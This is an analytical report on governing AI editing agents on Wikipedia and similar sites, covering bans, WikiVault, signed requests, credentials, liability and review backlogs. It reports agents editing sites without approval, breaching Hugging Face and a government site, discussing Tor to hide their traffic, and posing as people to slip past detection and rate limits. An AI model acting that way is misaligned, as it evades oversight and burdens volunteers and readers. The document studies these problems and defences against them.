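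Some promotional edits involve little writing. The software company's agent, for instance, moved a mention of a data breach out of the opening paragraph. Moving text does not generate it and arguably does not rewrite it. If the agent saved the edit, editors could object that it had no bot approval. If an employee made the change on the agent's advice, neither the approval requirement nor the ban on generating or rewriting text would clearly forbid it, and editors would have to rely on the rules about neutrality and conflicts of interest.

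### The German, Spanish and French rules

A month earlier, German Wikipedia's editors had voted 208 to 108 for a stricter ban, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content while other language editions take a softer approach* (2026). It prohibits text that language models have written or edited, on discussion pages as well as in articles, with exceptions for spelling and grammar corrections and for fully checked translations. Editors may also use AI for research if they evaluate the material themselves.

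The German rule also bans AI tools that make edits without a person reviewing each change. The ban applies at any editing speed, and operators cannot apply for an exception by describing the task, so it settles the question that English Wikipedia's editors were debating. The drawback is that it bans harmless agents that repair links along with promotional ones.

Some opponents thought such a far-reaching decision should need a two-thirds majority. The proposal got 65.8% and would have fallen three votes short. Opponents also complained that editors had no reliable way to prove a violation. The policy partly addresses this by allowing blocks only when the evidence is very clear, so a careful agent could probably avoid one for a long time. Repeat offenders can lose their accounts permanently.

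According to Wiki Education, English Wikipedia already had a rule against AI-generated comments in talk page discussions. Even some supporters of the German ban thought that extending it to discussion pages was excessive. But there is a good case for including discussion pages, because an agent can defend a two-sentence edit with ten pages of argument, and volunteers have to read the argument before they can reject it.

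The Spanish edition prohibits using language models to create or expand articles and has no comparable allowances for copyediting and translation, according to Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use*. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) lists the French edition's generative AI policy among those that prohibit language models or substantially restrict them. An operator whose agent edits in several languages has to comply with each edition's rules.

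### WikiVault on Korean Wikipedia

Korean Wikipedia's editors adopted a language model instead. Their edition has about a tenth as many articles as the English one but, by one editor's estimate, only 2.5% as many active contributors. Many of its articles are translations. WikiVault, a tool written by a Korean volunteer with support from Wikimedia Korea, translates English articles and preserves their links, references and templates. It can also draft new articles from web searches, though editors rarely use it for that.

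The developer and Wikimedia Korea deliberately made WikiVault a little hard to reach by requiring editors to switch it on in their settings. One person involved feared that others would otherwise create many articles quickly and leave the community to clean them up. Every edit made with the tool carries a tag, and a notice tells users that they must review the translation themselves. The tool's backers did not announce it to the wider community until people could try it, because they expected a general debate about AI to be long and unproductive.

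Song and colleagues interviewed ten WikiVault users and analysed the edition's public records from July 2024 to 23 February 2026. They found that only 55 editors had used WikiVault since its release in May 2025. Those editors had created 7,607 articles with it, about 138 each, which made up 11% of the edition's new articles. WikiVault edits accounted for 27% of all text added. Nearly 80% of the users had made more than 1,000 edits before they tried WikiVault.

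The researchers then compared articles made using WikiVault with similar ones made without it. For new articles, they matched 4,360 pairs by topic, week of creation and whether an English version existed. The WikiVault articles were 68% longer at first and still 65% longer twelve weeks later. In the week of their creation, they were about 14 percentage points more likely to have some text removed, but the difference had fallen to two points by the following week.

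The researchers matched 1,767 pairs of existing articles by length, readership, topic and recent editing. In the week after a WikiVault edit, an article was eight percentage points more likely than its match to receive another edit. The difference had faded by the fourth week.

This could mean that the translations needed little repair, or that nobody checked them. The backlog suggests that at least some went unchecked. One administrator counted 3,366 articles in the category for unreviewed translations. One user published translations immediately and added them to a personal list to review later. Editors set up a separate category for WikiVault articles and a team to work through it, but the backlog persisted. On 23 February 2026, the community limited how much each user could do with the tool each day.

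The records that Song and colleagues used end on the same day, so they cannot show whether the limit worked. The study also does not measure the articles' accuracy. All the interviewees had used WikiVault, and editors who avoided the tool may have a lower opinion of it. One interviewee later became a co-author but did not analyse their own interview.

Even so, the study is good evidence about review capacity. A few dozen experienced volunteers, acting in good faith and using a tool that labelled their edits, produced more than their colleagues could review. A daily limit is a sensible response because these volunteers want to keep their accounts. But an operator with disposable accounts could divide the work among 50 of them and stay below the limit on each.

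WikiVault can also carry a promoter's work into another language. Several interviewees said they generally trusted English Wikipedia's choice of sources, and one said that checking those sources from Korea was often impractical. If an editor translated the article on inventory management while it still named Palletra, the mention would probably survive in Korean after English editors removed it, even though nobody in Korea had any interest in promoting the company.

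### Rules at OpenStreetMap, Stack Overflow and Debian

OpenStreetMap's volunteers ask anyone planning an automated edit to document it and discuss it first with the mappers it would affect. If someone skips this process, others may revert the edits for that reason alone. English Wikipedia lets editors revert a banned user's edits simply because the user is banned, but it mainly responds to an unapproved bot by blocking the account.

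Whether editors revert all of an agent's edits or only the bad ones matters when new accounts are easy to create. Suppose an unapproved agent has made 20 edits, and editors have noticed problems with two. If they block the account and revert only those two, the other 18 stay online. Reverting all 20 would remove any good edits too, but it would also defeat the operator's purpose in using the account.

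In December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release, the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow banned answers written with it. The site's volunteer moderators said such answers were easy to produce and looked plausible but were too often wrong. They could penalise people for posting ChatGPT answers, even ones that were otherwise acceptable. The following year, many moderators went on strike after the company that owns the site restricted their power to suspend people for suspected AI use. Enforcing a ban on AI text can therefore depend on whether the site's owner accepts the moderators' judgement of the evidence.

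Stack Overflow also makes users earn privileges through other people's votes. Users with fewer than 2,000 reputation points need approval for their edits to other people's posts. English Wikipedia grants autoconfirmed status without other editors' approval, and the Orangemoody accounts earned it with useless edits. Requiring that approval would make replacement accounts harder to establish, though an operator could have its accounts vote for one another.

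In 2026, volunteers who build the Debian operating system considered a proposal in Debian's *General Resolution* to exclude language models from direct contributions, such as packaging and documentation. The proposal would leave outside software that Debian distributes for a later decision. Its supporters accept that enforcement could be difficult, but they call the ban a statement of intent and trust the community to follow it in good faith.

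That trust has a firmer basis at Debian than it would have at Wikipedia. Uploaders have to sign each package with a cryptographic key that the project recognises, and members normally check one another's identity before accepting a key. A Debian contributor who ignored the ban would risk losing a place in the project that took months to earn, while a Wikipedia editor can start again with a new username.

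### Judging the edit or its author

One side of the dispute holds that editors should judge an edit by its content, because a correct date helps readers no matter who supplied it. Editors also make mistakes when they try to identify machine-written text, and banning such text makes the consequences of each mistake more serious. Some people contribute only because they have help. A newcomer to Korean Wikipedia told Song and colleagues that he might have dropped out without WikiVault. Another user, who is neurodivergent, found it particularly hard to start an article from scratch.

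The other side argues that checking generated text takes up volunteers' time. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an "informal social contract", under which editors put significant effort into their contributions so that others do not have to clean up after them. Someone who spends an hour writing a paragraph has usually read the sources, but generating one takes ten seconds and may leave that reading to a volunteer.

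A simple calculation shows when this argument succeeds. Let g be the share of machine-written contributions worth keeping, b the volunteer time that a good one saves, and k the time it takes to check one. Checking them is worthwhile if

g·b > k, or g > k / b.

If a paragraph takes an hour to write and 20 minutes to check (both figures are invented), more than a third of AI-written paragraphs must be good for checking them to save time. The flagged articles that Wiki Education checked would have fallen short, since more than two-thirds failed verification. But if 90% of paragraphs were good, every 20 minutes of checking would save an average of 54 minutes of writing, and a ban would waste useful work. The accuracy argument for a ban therefore weakens as models improve.

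Bias in the selection of facts takes longer to check. If an editor has to spend three hours comparing an article with the literature to decide whether a vendor deserves its mention, k is larger than b. Checking then isn't worthwhile even if every edit is good, and a better model does not reduce the time it takes.

Some editors also want Wikipedia to be written by people, a preference that doesn't depend on how good AI models are or how much work it takes to check their text. Barkeep49, an influential editor who predicted many of the problems with AI, told Reporters' Lab that human authorship was important to Wikipedians and hoped readers would come to see its advantages. Supporters of the German ban hoped it would distinguish Wikipedia from the rest of the web, according to heise online's *German-language Wikipedia considers comprehensive AI ban*.

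The following table shows how the two approaches and the disclosure rule apply to four edits, assuming editors know how each edit was made. In practice, they often do not.

| Edit | Judged by its content | Judged by its author | Under the disclosure rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unapproved agent corrects a date, for nobody's benefit | Keep | Remove | No breach |
| The agent cites a source that does not support its sentence | Remove, once somebody checks | Remove | No breach |
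| Palletra's agent adds the accurate sentence about barcodes | Probably keep | Remove | Breach if undisclosed |
| A Palletra employee writes the same sentence by hand as part of the job | Probably keep | No objection | Breach if undisclosed |

Palletra's sentence is equally biased in the last two rows, but a ban on AI authorship prohibits it only when an agent wrote it. Such a ban stops some hidden promotion as a side effect. It cannot replace the disclosure rules, which address the bias directly but require editors to prove a connection with the company.

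Judging edits by content works reasonably well when a volunteer with no stake in the subject uses a model to tidy a paragraph, but it works badly for an agent that serves an operator, because the most damaging fault takes the longest to find. English Wikipedia's exceptions reflect part of this distinction, since they allow a model to polish a person's text but not to decide what it contains.

### What a ban can do about undetected agents

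An undetected agent can ignore a ban, and the ban does little to change how often the agent's edits survive. One voter in the German debate called the proposal well-intentioned but unenforceable without detection methods and procedures.

Its main benefit comes after detection, when volunteers can cite the rule instead of arguing about sources and neutrality. In the earlier example, volunteers removed 950 promotional edits by one operator. If each removal took half an hour of argument, the total would be 475 hours. If the edits came from an admitted or obvious agent and each revert took five minutes, it would be about 79 hours. Hannah Clover, the 2024 Wikimedian of the Year, praised the English guideline to Reporters' Lab as simple and clear. That clarity saves volunteers' time even if the agent's operator never reads the guideline.

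The time a ban saves depends on how much evidence of AI use editors need. English Wikipedia's guideline says that some people write like language models, and that style alone does not justify sanctions. Editors can still revert the text for other faults. But when a contributor denies using AI, editors may have to argue about authorship before they can cite the ban, which can take longer than arguing about the sources.

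A ban also removes the excuse that AI editing was a plausible interpretation of the rules. TomWikiAssist could make that excuse for its unapproved editing, and a company could have said much the same about generated text before March 2026. An employee can now cite a published rule when refusing a manager's request to have an agent rewrite the company's article. An agency that sells AI-written articles can no longer honestly promise clients that the work complies with Wikipedia's rules. These effects are strongest for businesses with a reputation to protect.

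Lebleu noted that the threat of a ban gives agents a reason to hide what they are. The approval process offsets this somewhat if operators can realistically get approval for narrow, useful tasks. A volunteer whose agent repairs links would then have a reason to apply, while someone using an agent for promotion would not, because the application asks for the operator's name and a description of the task.

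## Tying an agent to a responsible operator

An approved bot has a named operator because somebody chose to apply for approval. For an unapproved agent, editors have an account name and some technical records, which seldom identify a person or company that could answer for its edits. Better evidence could come from signatures on the agent's web traffic, registered identifiers, credentials that limit each person to one account, or the model provider's records.

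### Signed requests

Websites mostly recognise automated visitors by their internet addresses and the name each program sends with its requests. The name proves little. *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, a presentation by Petrillo and Müller of the Wikimedia Foundation's product staff, warns that "anyone can pretend to be 'AIbot'". An address on a rented server proves little more, since it identifies only the cloud company.

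Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose a cryptographic alternative. Meunier works at Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, and Major works at Google. They wrote the proposal for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. It works as follows:

1. The agent's provider creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
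2. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the web address.
3. The wiki's server fetches the public key from that address and uses it to check the signature. It can keep a copy of the key for later requests.
4. If the signature is valid, the wiki knows that the request came from somebody who holds a key published at that address.

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether it has permission to do what it is doing. If 10,000 customers use one provider's agents, all their edits may carry the same web address. A wiki that blocks the address would block both the volunteer who repairs links and the promoter. The proposal allows several signatures on one request, so an agency could add its own signature to the provider's.

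Edits also need more protection than the basic signature gives. Because most automated traffic only reads pages, the proposal requires the signature to cover the website's name but not the request's content, which includes the text of an edit. Anyone who intercepted a signed request could reuse its signature to submit different text to the same wiki until the signature expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. A wiki could prevent this reuse by requiring agents to also sign a digest, a short code computed from the content, which the proposal permits.

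The standard is unfinished. According to *web-bot-auth*, an online explainer, the IETF's working group planned to submit its specifications for approval by the end of April 2026, but it was still publishing drafts on 1 September. The current draft expires in March 2027. Cloudflare already checks these signatures for websites that use its services.

Signatures would mainly stop impersonation and keep honest operators from being mistaken for someone else. They could also have helped the moderator of DseWiki, who deleted pages for weeks without knowing whom to contact. If OpenAI had signed all the traffic leaving its test servers, the moderator could have traced the first edits in May. Some traffic might still have gone unsigned. eSecurity Planet reports that the agents discussed using Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, in their messages. A company cannot easily add a signature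 to encrypted traffic that its agent sends through Tor.

A promoter can leave requests unsigned. Most web traffic has no signature, so an unsigned edit could come from a person using an ordinary browser or from an agent imitating one. Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature is not evidence of either. They also accept that an operator can abandon a web address and set up another, because they designed the system for honest programs that want websites to recognise them. If a new address cost 10 and the operator lost it each time editors removed an edit, the break-even survival rate in the earlier example would rise only from about 1% to about 2%.

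Checking signatures is little burden for a large site, but it exposes a small wiki to a new security risk. The wiki's server has to fetch a key from an address that the visitor chose, so an attacker could make the server contact machines it should not. The agents that misused Wikimedia's citation tool were apparently also trying to get a server to fetch data for them. A wiki can limit what its server fetches, or it can pay a company such as Cloudflare to check signatures, but then it depends on that company's judgement about which agents to recognise.

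### Identifiers that lead to an operator

A web address doesn't identify a responsible operator until someone connects it to a person or company. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a companion draft, describes a machine-readable card on which an agent's provider states the agent's identity, purpose, expected rate of requests and keys. Providers write their own cards, so a card, like the notice on TomWikiAssist's user page, helps editors only if it is true. A promoter can list an agent's purpose as "research assistant".

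A stronger identifier would need an independent check. For example, a registrar could verify an agency's company registration and a named contact, then issue the agency a number. The agency's agents would attach the number to every edit, with a signature so that nobody else could use it. The wiki would check with the registrar that the number is valid. Editors would see only the number, but the registrar would release the agency's name if a small group of trusted users found a serious breach of the rules.

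The main benefit would be that editors could link the agency's edits to one another without learning anyone's name. If all the agency's agents carry one number, an editor who catches the agency promoting a dentist can immediately find its edits for a hotel and a software company. In the break-even example, a failed edit that led to the loss of just one other article raised the required survival rate to about 50%.

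But an agency can register a shell company. If that costs 500 and the company's agents make 100 edits before editors catch them, registration adds 5 to the cost of each edit. The break-even rate then rises only from about 1% to about 1.5%. The registrar could check who owns each company, but that would make registration slower and more expensive for everyone. A hobbyist would have to show identity documents to repair dead links, and the registrar would hold a list of names that hackers and governments might want.

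A more basic problem is that a rule requiring identifiers only from agents has no effect on an agent that passes for a person. To close that loophole, a wiki would have to ask every editor, human or not, for some kind of proof.

### One account per person

A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person who has received only one such credential from a given issuer. The issuer might be a government office or a bank. It checks the applicant in person or against official documents, makes sure they don't already have a credential, and stores a secret number, k, on their phone in a form the issuer cannot read.

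When the holder registers on Wikipedia, the phone proves mathematically that it has a valid credential without showing which one. It also computes a code:

code = h(k, site),

where h is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The same person always gets the same code on Wikipedia, so the site can refuse a second account. On OpenStreetMap, the code is different, and the two sites cannot match them. Wikipedia never learns the person's name, and the issuer never learns that the person edits Wikipedia.

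Such a system would make accounts much harder to replace. The Orangemoody network would have needed credentials from 381 people for its 381 accounts. But Wiki-PR said it paid hundreds of real people to edit. If that was true, each of them could have had a valid credential.

A credential proves that a person obtained it, but not that the same person is making the edits. Its holder can register an account and hand it to an agent, or rent it to an agency. Suppose an agency rents credentials for 50 each and loses one every time editors remove an edit. The break-even rate rises to about 6%. An operator whose edits survive 5% of the time would then lose about 7 per attempt, so even a modest rental price could make promotion unprofitable. But if each account makes ten edits before editors block it, the credential costs only 5 per edit and the break-even rate falls to about 1.5%. The benefit of requiring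 credentials therefore depends on how quickly editors block an account and whether they then revert all its edits.

The requirement would hardly affect companies that promote only themselves. A marketing department with six employees has six credentials, and it needs only one account to add a promotional sentence about barcodes.

The system would also create problems for honest editors. Some people have no documents that an issuer would accept, and others would be afraid to ask a hostile government for a credential, even one the government could not trace. The issuer must also be honest, because a corrupt one could create credentials for people who do not exist. A strict limit of one account per person would also rule out the legitimate second accounts that Wikipedia now allows.

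### Searching an AI company's records

The company that supplies a model may hold the best evidence of who operates an agent. A wiki could send the company the text of a suspicious edit, the article's title and the time. The company would search its records for an agent that saved that text to that page, find the customer's account and decide what to tell the wiki. It could also suspend the customer without telling the wiki.

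OpenAI's review of its own agents gives some idea of what such searches involve. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which retells a Guardian report, describes how the company searched its records month by month, using AI to look for cases where models changed websites or used passwords and other credentials. OpenAI estimated that one person would need about 66 million years to read that much plain text. Agents had entered a New South Wales government website in June, but OpenAI didn't discover this until 29 September, and it told the state government after a 48-hour review. A promotional edit that stayed up for three months would already have had most of its effect.

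Answering a wiki's request should take much less work than OpenAI's open-ended review, because an editor can name the page and the minute of the edit, while OpenAI does not know which websites its agents may have changed. If OpenAI can search its records by web address, each edit might take only seconds of computing. Staff would still have to check that the request is genuine, since a business could pose as a wiki to find out which of its critics wrote an unflattering paragraph about it.

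Editors could send an AI company a list of 20 suspicious accounts and ask only which of them the same customer controls. The answer would reveal the link that most damages a promoter's finances, but the customer would stay anonymous unless somebody had grounds for a legal demand. No rule currently obliges an AI company to answer.

Open-weight models are the largest gap, because their developers have no record of what the models write on other people's machines. OpenAI's report on malicious uses of its models describes an influence operation that had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts on scores of platforms, and that also used locally deployed models, especially Chinese ones. OpenAI knew much of this because a ChatGPT user had described the operation to the chatbot, and it would have had little to find if the user had been more discreet. Promoters need less capable models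 than most criminals do, because writing a neutral sentence about warehouse software is easy.

A model company's records can also identify only a middleman. If an agency uses editing software built on the company's model, the company's customer is the software firm, which may have thousands of users of its own.

| Mechanism | Who issues or keeps it | Who checks it | What the wiki learns | How a promoter avoids it |
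|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed request | The agent's provider or operator | The wiki's server | A web address and a key | By leaving requests unsigned |
| Registered identifier | A registrar | The wiki, with the registrar's help | A number that leads to an operator | By posing as a person or registering a shell company |
| Personhood credential | An issuer that examines each applicant | The wiki, at registration | That the holder has no other account there | By renting or borrowing credentials |
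| AI company's records | The company | The company, at the wiki's request | Whatever the company agrees to say | By running an open-weight model privately |

An agency working for Palletra, the invented software vendor, could satisfy all these checks. Its provider signs the agent's requests, the agency is on the register, and an employee opens the account with a genuine credential. The provider's records contain ten trade articles and an instruction to cite them where relevant. Editors would know who ran the agent but have no proof that Palletra paid for the work. But unlike editors who have only a username, they could ask the agency to name its client, which the terms of use require it to do.

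### Editors who need anonymity

Wikipedia lets people edit under a pseudonym, and some editors depend on this. *A Forensic Qualitative Analysis of Contributions to Wikipedia from Anonymity Seeking Users* (Champion, McDonald and colleagues, 2019) lists harassment, government oppression and threats to a person's job or family among the reasons for hiding online. A journalist or activist may have to hide their location as well as their name, since anyone can look up the approximate location of an internet address.

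Tor hides a user's IP address by passing traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers. Wikipedia has tried to block edits through Tor since at least 2005, because a blocked user could otherwise return from a new address within minutes. An account can edit through Tor only if its owner has first built a good record without it, so the exception does little for people who need Tor's protection from the start.

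More than 11,000 edits got through the block on Tor between 2007 and 2018. Champion and colleagues grouped those made to English Wikipedia into 7,786 sessions and drew a random sample of 500, containing 738 edits to 438 articles. Four analysts used page histories, logs and discussions to reconstruct what each person had been doing. The sample included an edit war over the names and merits of South Asian schools, but many of the contributions followed Wikipedia's norms. In an earlier statistical comparison of the same collection, Tor users resembled newcomers and people who edited without accounts.

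These results are good evidence that wanting privacy does not make someone a bad editor. They are weaker evidence of what would happen if Wikipedia lifted the block, because the sample contains only people who got past it. Champion and colleagues acknowledge that it may overrepresent determined or technically skilled users. The edits also predate AI agents. If Tor were unblocked, an operator whose agent makes thousands of edits would have a strong reason to use it, and the share of good contributions could fall even if every human Tor user behaved as before.

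Personhood credentials might help. If Wikipedia could block a credential's code instead of an IP address, it could let a journalist edit through Tor and still exclude a vandal whose only credential it had blocked. Signed requests and registered identifiers offer no comparable benefit to people, and a wiki that required them of everyone would exclude the contributors Champion and colleagues studied.

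Wikipedia's rule against revealing another user's identity protects the same people, but it makes an agent's claim about its operator harder to check, as when TomWikiAssist named its supposed operator. Editors who repeat the name to ask about it risk breaking the rule or spreading a false accusation. Removing the name from public view and passing it to the trusted users who already handle private evidence of paid editing would avoid most of the harm. Those users could ask the named person whether they run the agent, or check a registered identifier if there was one. An agent's statement by itself should count for very little, since the operator can tell it what to say.

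Editors can insist on a reachable operator without publishing the operator's legal name, so the rule doesn't entitle anyone to keep running an agent anonymously. In bot approval, a pseudonymous account can already apply to run a bot and take responsibility for it.

### The Wikimedia Foundation's demand and OpenAI's replies

When the Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2026 on the agents it had found on its sites, it asked that AI companies' systems, at a minimum, behave in a way that nonprofit website owners "can easily identify", and that the owners be able to "choose how they interact with our services". Bot Mutiny also quotes the Foundation as saying that AI companies are leaving the burden to everyone else, including small organisations that may lack the tools to fight back.

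When a company runs its own agents, signed requests could meet much of the first demand. Meeting the second requires sites to set rules for the agents they recognise, and agents to follow them. A wiki might let a signed agent read articles at a limited rate and post requests on talk pages, but refuse its edits to articles. This would give honest operators a reason to sign, whereas blocking every signed agent would give operators a reason to hide theirs.

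OpenAI did not respond when The Record asked about the Foundation's findings, according to Greig's *Wikimedia Foundation*. In an interview with Politico on the day the findings appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Altman was talking about AI in general, but on a wiki the harm falls mostly on volunteers.

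OpenAI had already started to notify affected organisations. Its page *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* is named after its agents' July intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), the company calls unwanted posts on other people's websites "agent spam" and acknowledges that they may alter information and need cleaning up. Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) reported that it had alerted more than 100 organisations by early October. An earlier news story carried by Euronext said the company was also working on a framework for reporting misalignment. These notices reach a site months after the event, whereas the Foundation wants to recognise an agent when it arrives.

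On 30 October, OpenAI promised in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* to honour a shared signal in robots.txt, a file in which websites leave instructions for automated visitors. The signal lets a site state whether AI companies may train models on its content, without writing separate rules for each company. It does not cover agents that edit. Compliance with robots.txt is also voluntary, and Petrillo and Müller report that some crawlers already ignore it on Wikimedia's sites.

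Companies are writing most of the technical rules for agents. In December 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and the payments company Block set up the Agentic AI Foundation to maintain shared standards, including one for connecting agents to websites and data. Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, Bloomberg and Cloudflare joined. Open Future's *Why Wikimedia Needs a Seat at the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), an opinion piece by Alek Tarkowski, argues that standards written mainly by companies may put the smooth running of agents ahead of the interests of the sites they use, and that Wikimedia should represent the knowledge commons. Wikimedia could usefully ask that agents identify themselves by default when they save an edit. An operator who wanted to hide would then have to switch the identification off, which would be evidence of intent.

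### Runaway agents and customers' campaigns

Politicians and prosecutors responded to the incidents of 2026 mainly by asking whether AI companies should pay for the damage. Greig reports that at a US Senate hearing around the end of September, members of both parties suggested that companies should be liable for harm their agents cause. In a letter of 4 August about the Hugging Face intrusion, US state attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI that it might have broken state and federal laws, including those on consumer protection and data privacy, and asked it to preserve its records.

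These proposals fit DseWiki well. OpenAI built the agents, set their tasks and ran them on servers it controlled, and nobody outside the company had asked for the edits. It could stop the agents and held the evidence. Making OpenAI pay for the clean-up would give it a reason to monitor its agents before a volunteer has to, and the moderator would not have to prove which employee made which mistake.

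In a promotional campaign, by contrast, the customer and its agency should be the first to answer for an agent's edits. Suppose Palletra's agency tells an AI agent to insert favourable sentences, and the agent does so without malfunctioning. The agency and Palletra chose the goal and stand to profit, while the model's developer may know nothing about Wikipedia's rules on paid editing or who the agency's client is. The terms of use already require the agency and Palletra to disclose their roles, and breaking those terms may expose them to a legal claim.

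If the law made developers liable for every customer's hidden promotion, they would have to monitor what all their customers write about companies. They might also refuse harmless work, such as drafting an openly declared edit request. Agencies could move to open-weight models, whose developers cannot monitor them. A narrower duty would begin when a wiki gives the developer solid evidence of a campaign. The developer would then have to preserve the relevant records, investigate, and stop the customer if the investigation confirmed the evidence. A developer that ignored such a notice would have a much weaker claim to be only a supplier.

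TomWikiAssist falls between these cases because Jacobs gave the agent only a loose goal. The bot policy still makes the operator responsible. This is sensible, since Jacobs could have checked the edits or switched the agent off. Anthropic supplied the model but did not run the account. Anthropic would bear more responsibility if it knew the model had a dangerous fault that an ordinary operator could not have noticed.

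Damages are also easier to prove after an outage, when the website's owner can add up server bills and staff time, than after a biased edit. An accurate sentence that mentions Palletra may take up half an hour of a volunteer's unpaid time and mislead readers in ways that are hard to value in money. Competitors may be better placed to sue, as in the Munich case over covert advertising, because they can point to lost sales.

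Liability deters an operator only if somebody can identify them. Suppose a court would award 20,000 for a hidden campaign, and each removed edit carries a one-in-1,000 chance of exposing the operator. The expected penalty is then 20 per removed edit, which raises the share of edits that must survive for the campaign to break even from about 1% to about 3%. If the chance of exposure were one in ten, the expected penalty would be 2,000 and the break-even share about 67%.

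## Reviewing edits when their number grows

Editors can review an edit without knowing who ran the agent behind it, so review still works against unsigned traffic, rented credentials and new accounts. But each review takes a volunteer's time, and an operator can produce edits much faster than volunteers can read them.

### Controls that apply whoever made the edit

Volunteers in Wikipedia's new pages patrol check every new article and redirect, unless its creator has the "autopatrolled" right, which is given to trusted editors. They look first for serious problems such as attack pages, copyright violations and vandalism, and a page doesn't have to be perfect to pass. English Wikipedia has long asked search engines not to index a new article until a patroller approves it or 90 days pass. That delay makes unreviewed articles less useful to promoters, which is presumably why the Orangemoody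 network had helper accounts mark its pages as reviewed.

New accounts cannot publish an article directly. They usually submit a draft to Articles for Creation, where a reviewer can accept, decline or reject it. The submitter can fix and resubmit a declined draft as often as they like, but cannot resubmit a rejected one.

Administrators can protect existing articles. Semi-protection stops anyone who isn't autoconfirmed from editing, and a stricter level requires an account to be at least 30 days old and to have made at least 500 edits. Administrators normally protect a page only after trouble has started, so protection does little for the millions of quiet articles where a promoter might add one sentence. The software also limits how many edits a new account can save per minute and how many accounts one internet address can register per day. Neither limit is much of an obstacle to an operator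 who edits slowly from many addresses.

A wiki can also hold edits back until someone approves them. Flagged Revisions, the software for this, shows most readers the last approved version of an article. German Wikipedia uses it on all articles. Jimmy Wales urged English Wikipedia to adopt it in January 2009, after vandals changed the articles on two living US senators to say that they had died. English Wikipedia tried a limited version called pending changes for two months in 2010, removed it in 2011 and decided in 2012 to bring it back. By 2021, editors were not using it widely even on articles about living people.

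Software does some of the checking. ORES, a scoring service that the Wikimedia Foundation introduced in 2015, estimated the probability that an edit was damaging, so that patrollers could look at the riskiest edits first. The Foundation has since replaced it with newer models. Some language editions also use Automoderator, which reverts edits whose risk score passes a threshold that local administrators choose.

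ClueBot NG reverts edits on English Wikipedia without waiting for a person. According to its operators, it catches about 40% of vandalism when set to revert no more than 0.1% of good edits. If 5,000 of 100,000 edits were vandalism (an invented share), it would undo about 2,000 of them and up to 95 good edits. Its low false-positive rate keeps it precise, unlike the sockpuppet models. It would still let through the sentence about Palletra because that sentence isn't vandalism.

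| Control | When it acts | What happens if no reviewer gets to the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Recent-changes patrol | After publication | The edit stays online |
| New pages patrol | After publication | The article stays online, at first hidden from search engines |
| Draft review | Before publication | The draft stays unpublished |
| Flagged Revisions | Before most readers see the edit | Readers keep seeing the older version |
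| Protection | Before saving | There is no queue, because accounts without the required rights cannot save |
| ClueBot NG | Seconds after publication | The edit stays online if its score is too low |

When volunteers fall behind, readers see more promotion if the site publishes edits before reviewing them. If edits need approval first, honest contributors have to wait too, and a correction to a false accusation can sit in the same queue as many advertisements.

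### When more drafts arrive than reviewers can clear

Suppose reviewers can clear 1,000 drafts a day. If 900 arrive each day, reviewers keep up and can also clear a backlog of 2,000 in 20 days. If 1,100 arrive each day, the backlog grows by 100 a day, reaching 3,000 in a month and 36,500 in a year. By then, a new draft waits more than five weeks for review.

The number of arrivals rose by only 22% between the two cases, but the first queue recovers from any shock and the second never does. Queues also get long before reviewers reach their limit, because drafts arrive unevenly. In the simplest mathematical model, with one reviewer and random arrivals, the average number of drafts on hand is

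ρ / (1 − ρ),

where ρ is the arrival rate divided by the rate at which the reviewer can work. The average is 9 drafts when ρ is 90%, and 99 drafts when it is 99%.

English Wikipedia had a similar increase in 2025. Samwalton9-WMF (2025), a Wikimedia Foundation employee, found in *How has the reviewer workload at English Wikipedia's Articles for Creation process…* that monthly draft submissions were about 23% higher than the earlier average, though they had started to fall again in the second half of the year. The number of reviews rose by about 25%, so reviewers kept up. The share of drafts they accepted hardly changed, which is some evidence that the extra drafts were not mostly machine-written rubbish. But the count leaves out drafts that administrators deleted without a formal review, and many fully AI-generated drafts may be deleted this way.

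The number of different drafts rose by about 13%, and the average number of submissions per draft rose by roughly 9%. Resubmitting is tedious for a person, but an AI agent can answer a reviewer's objections and resubmit the draft within minutes.

Volunteers sometimes hold drives to work through the queue together. After one drive, the backlog fell below 500 drafts in early June 2025, then began to grow again. During an earlier drive, in November 2023, the acceptance rate rose from about 16% to 31%. Reviewers thought this was because people took on longer and more complex drafts during drives, including good ones that had been waiting for some time. If so, a long queue is hardest on careful authors, because their drafts take more effort to judge.

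Figures for new pages patrol are less complete. On 25 March 2026, Wikipedia's *User:SDZeroBot/NPP sorting/STEM* (2026) listed 603 unreviewed articles in science and technology alone. The first article on the list dated from 6 September 2025, 200 days earlier. For comparison, a patrol newsletter from 2022 or before, preserved on Wikipedia's *User talk:Wugapodes*, gave the number of new articles as 2,000 a week.

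Reviewers were under strain before chatbots. The Signpost (2022) reported that in July 2022 a patroller asked the Foundation's trustees what they were doing to protect new pages patrol and draft review from "system overload". Submissions to academic journals, which also depend on volunteer reviewers, are now growing faster than Wikipedia's draft queue. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026) reports that journals on one large submission platform received 33% more manuscripts in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after growth of 17% the year before. At 33% a year, submissions would double in about two and a half years.

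Volunteers can clear a large backlog if it stops growing. Fifteen years ago, English Wikipedia had more than 314,000 articles tagged as unsourced, and by March 2026 about 39,000 were left, according to The Signpost. That is a net reduction of about 50 articles a day, which an operator with a few agents could easily offset by adding unsourced articles.

### More reviewers, fewer submissions or random checks

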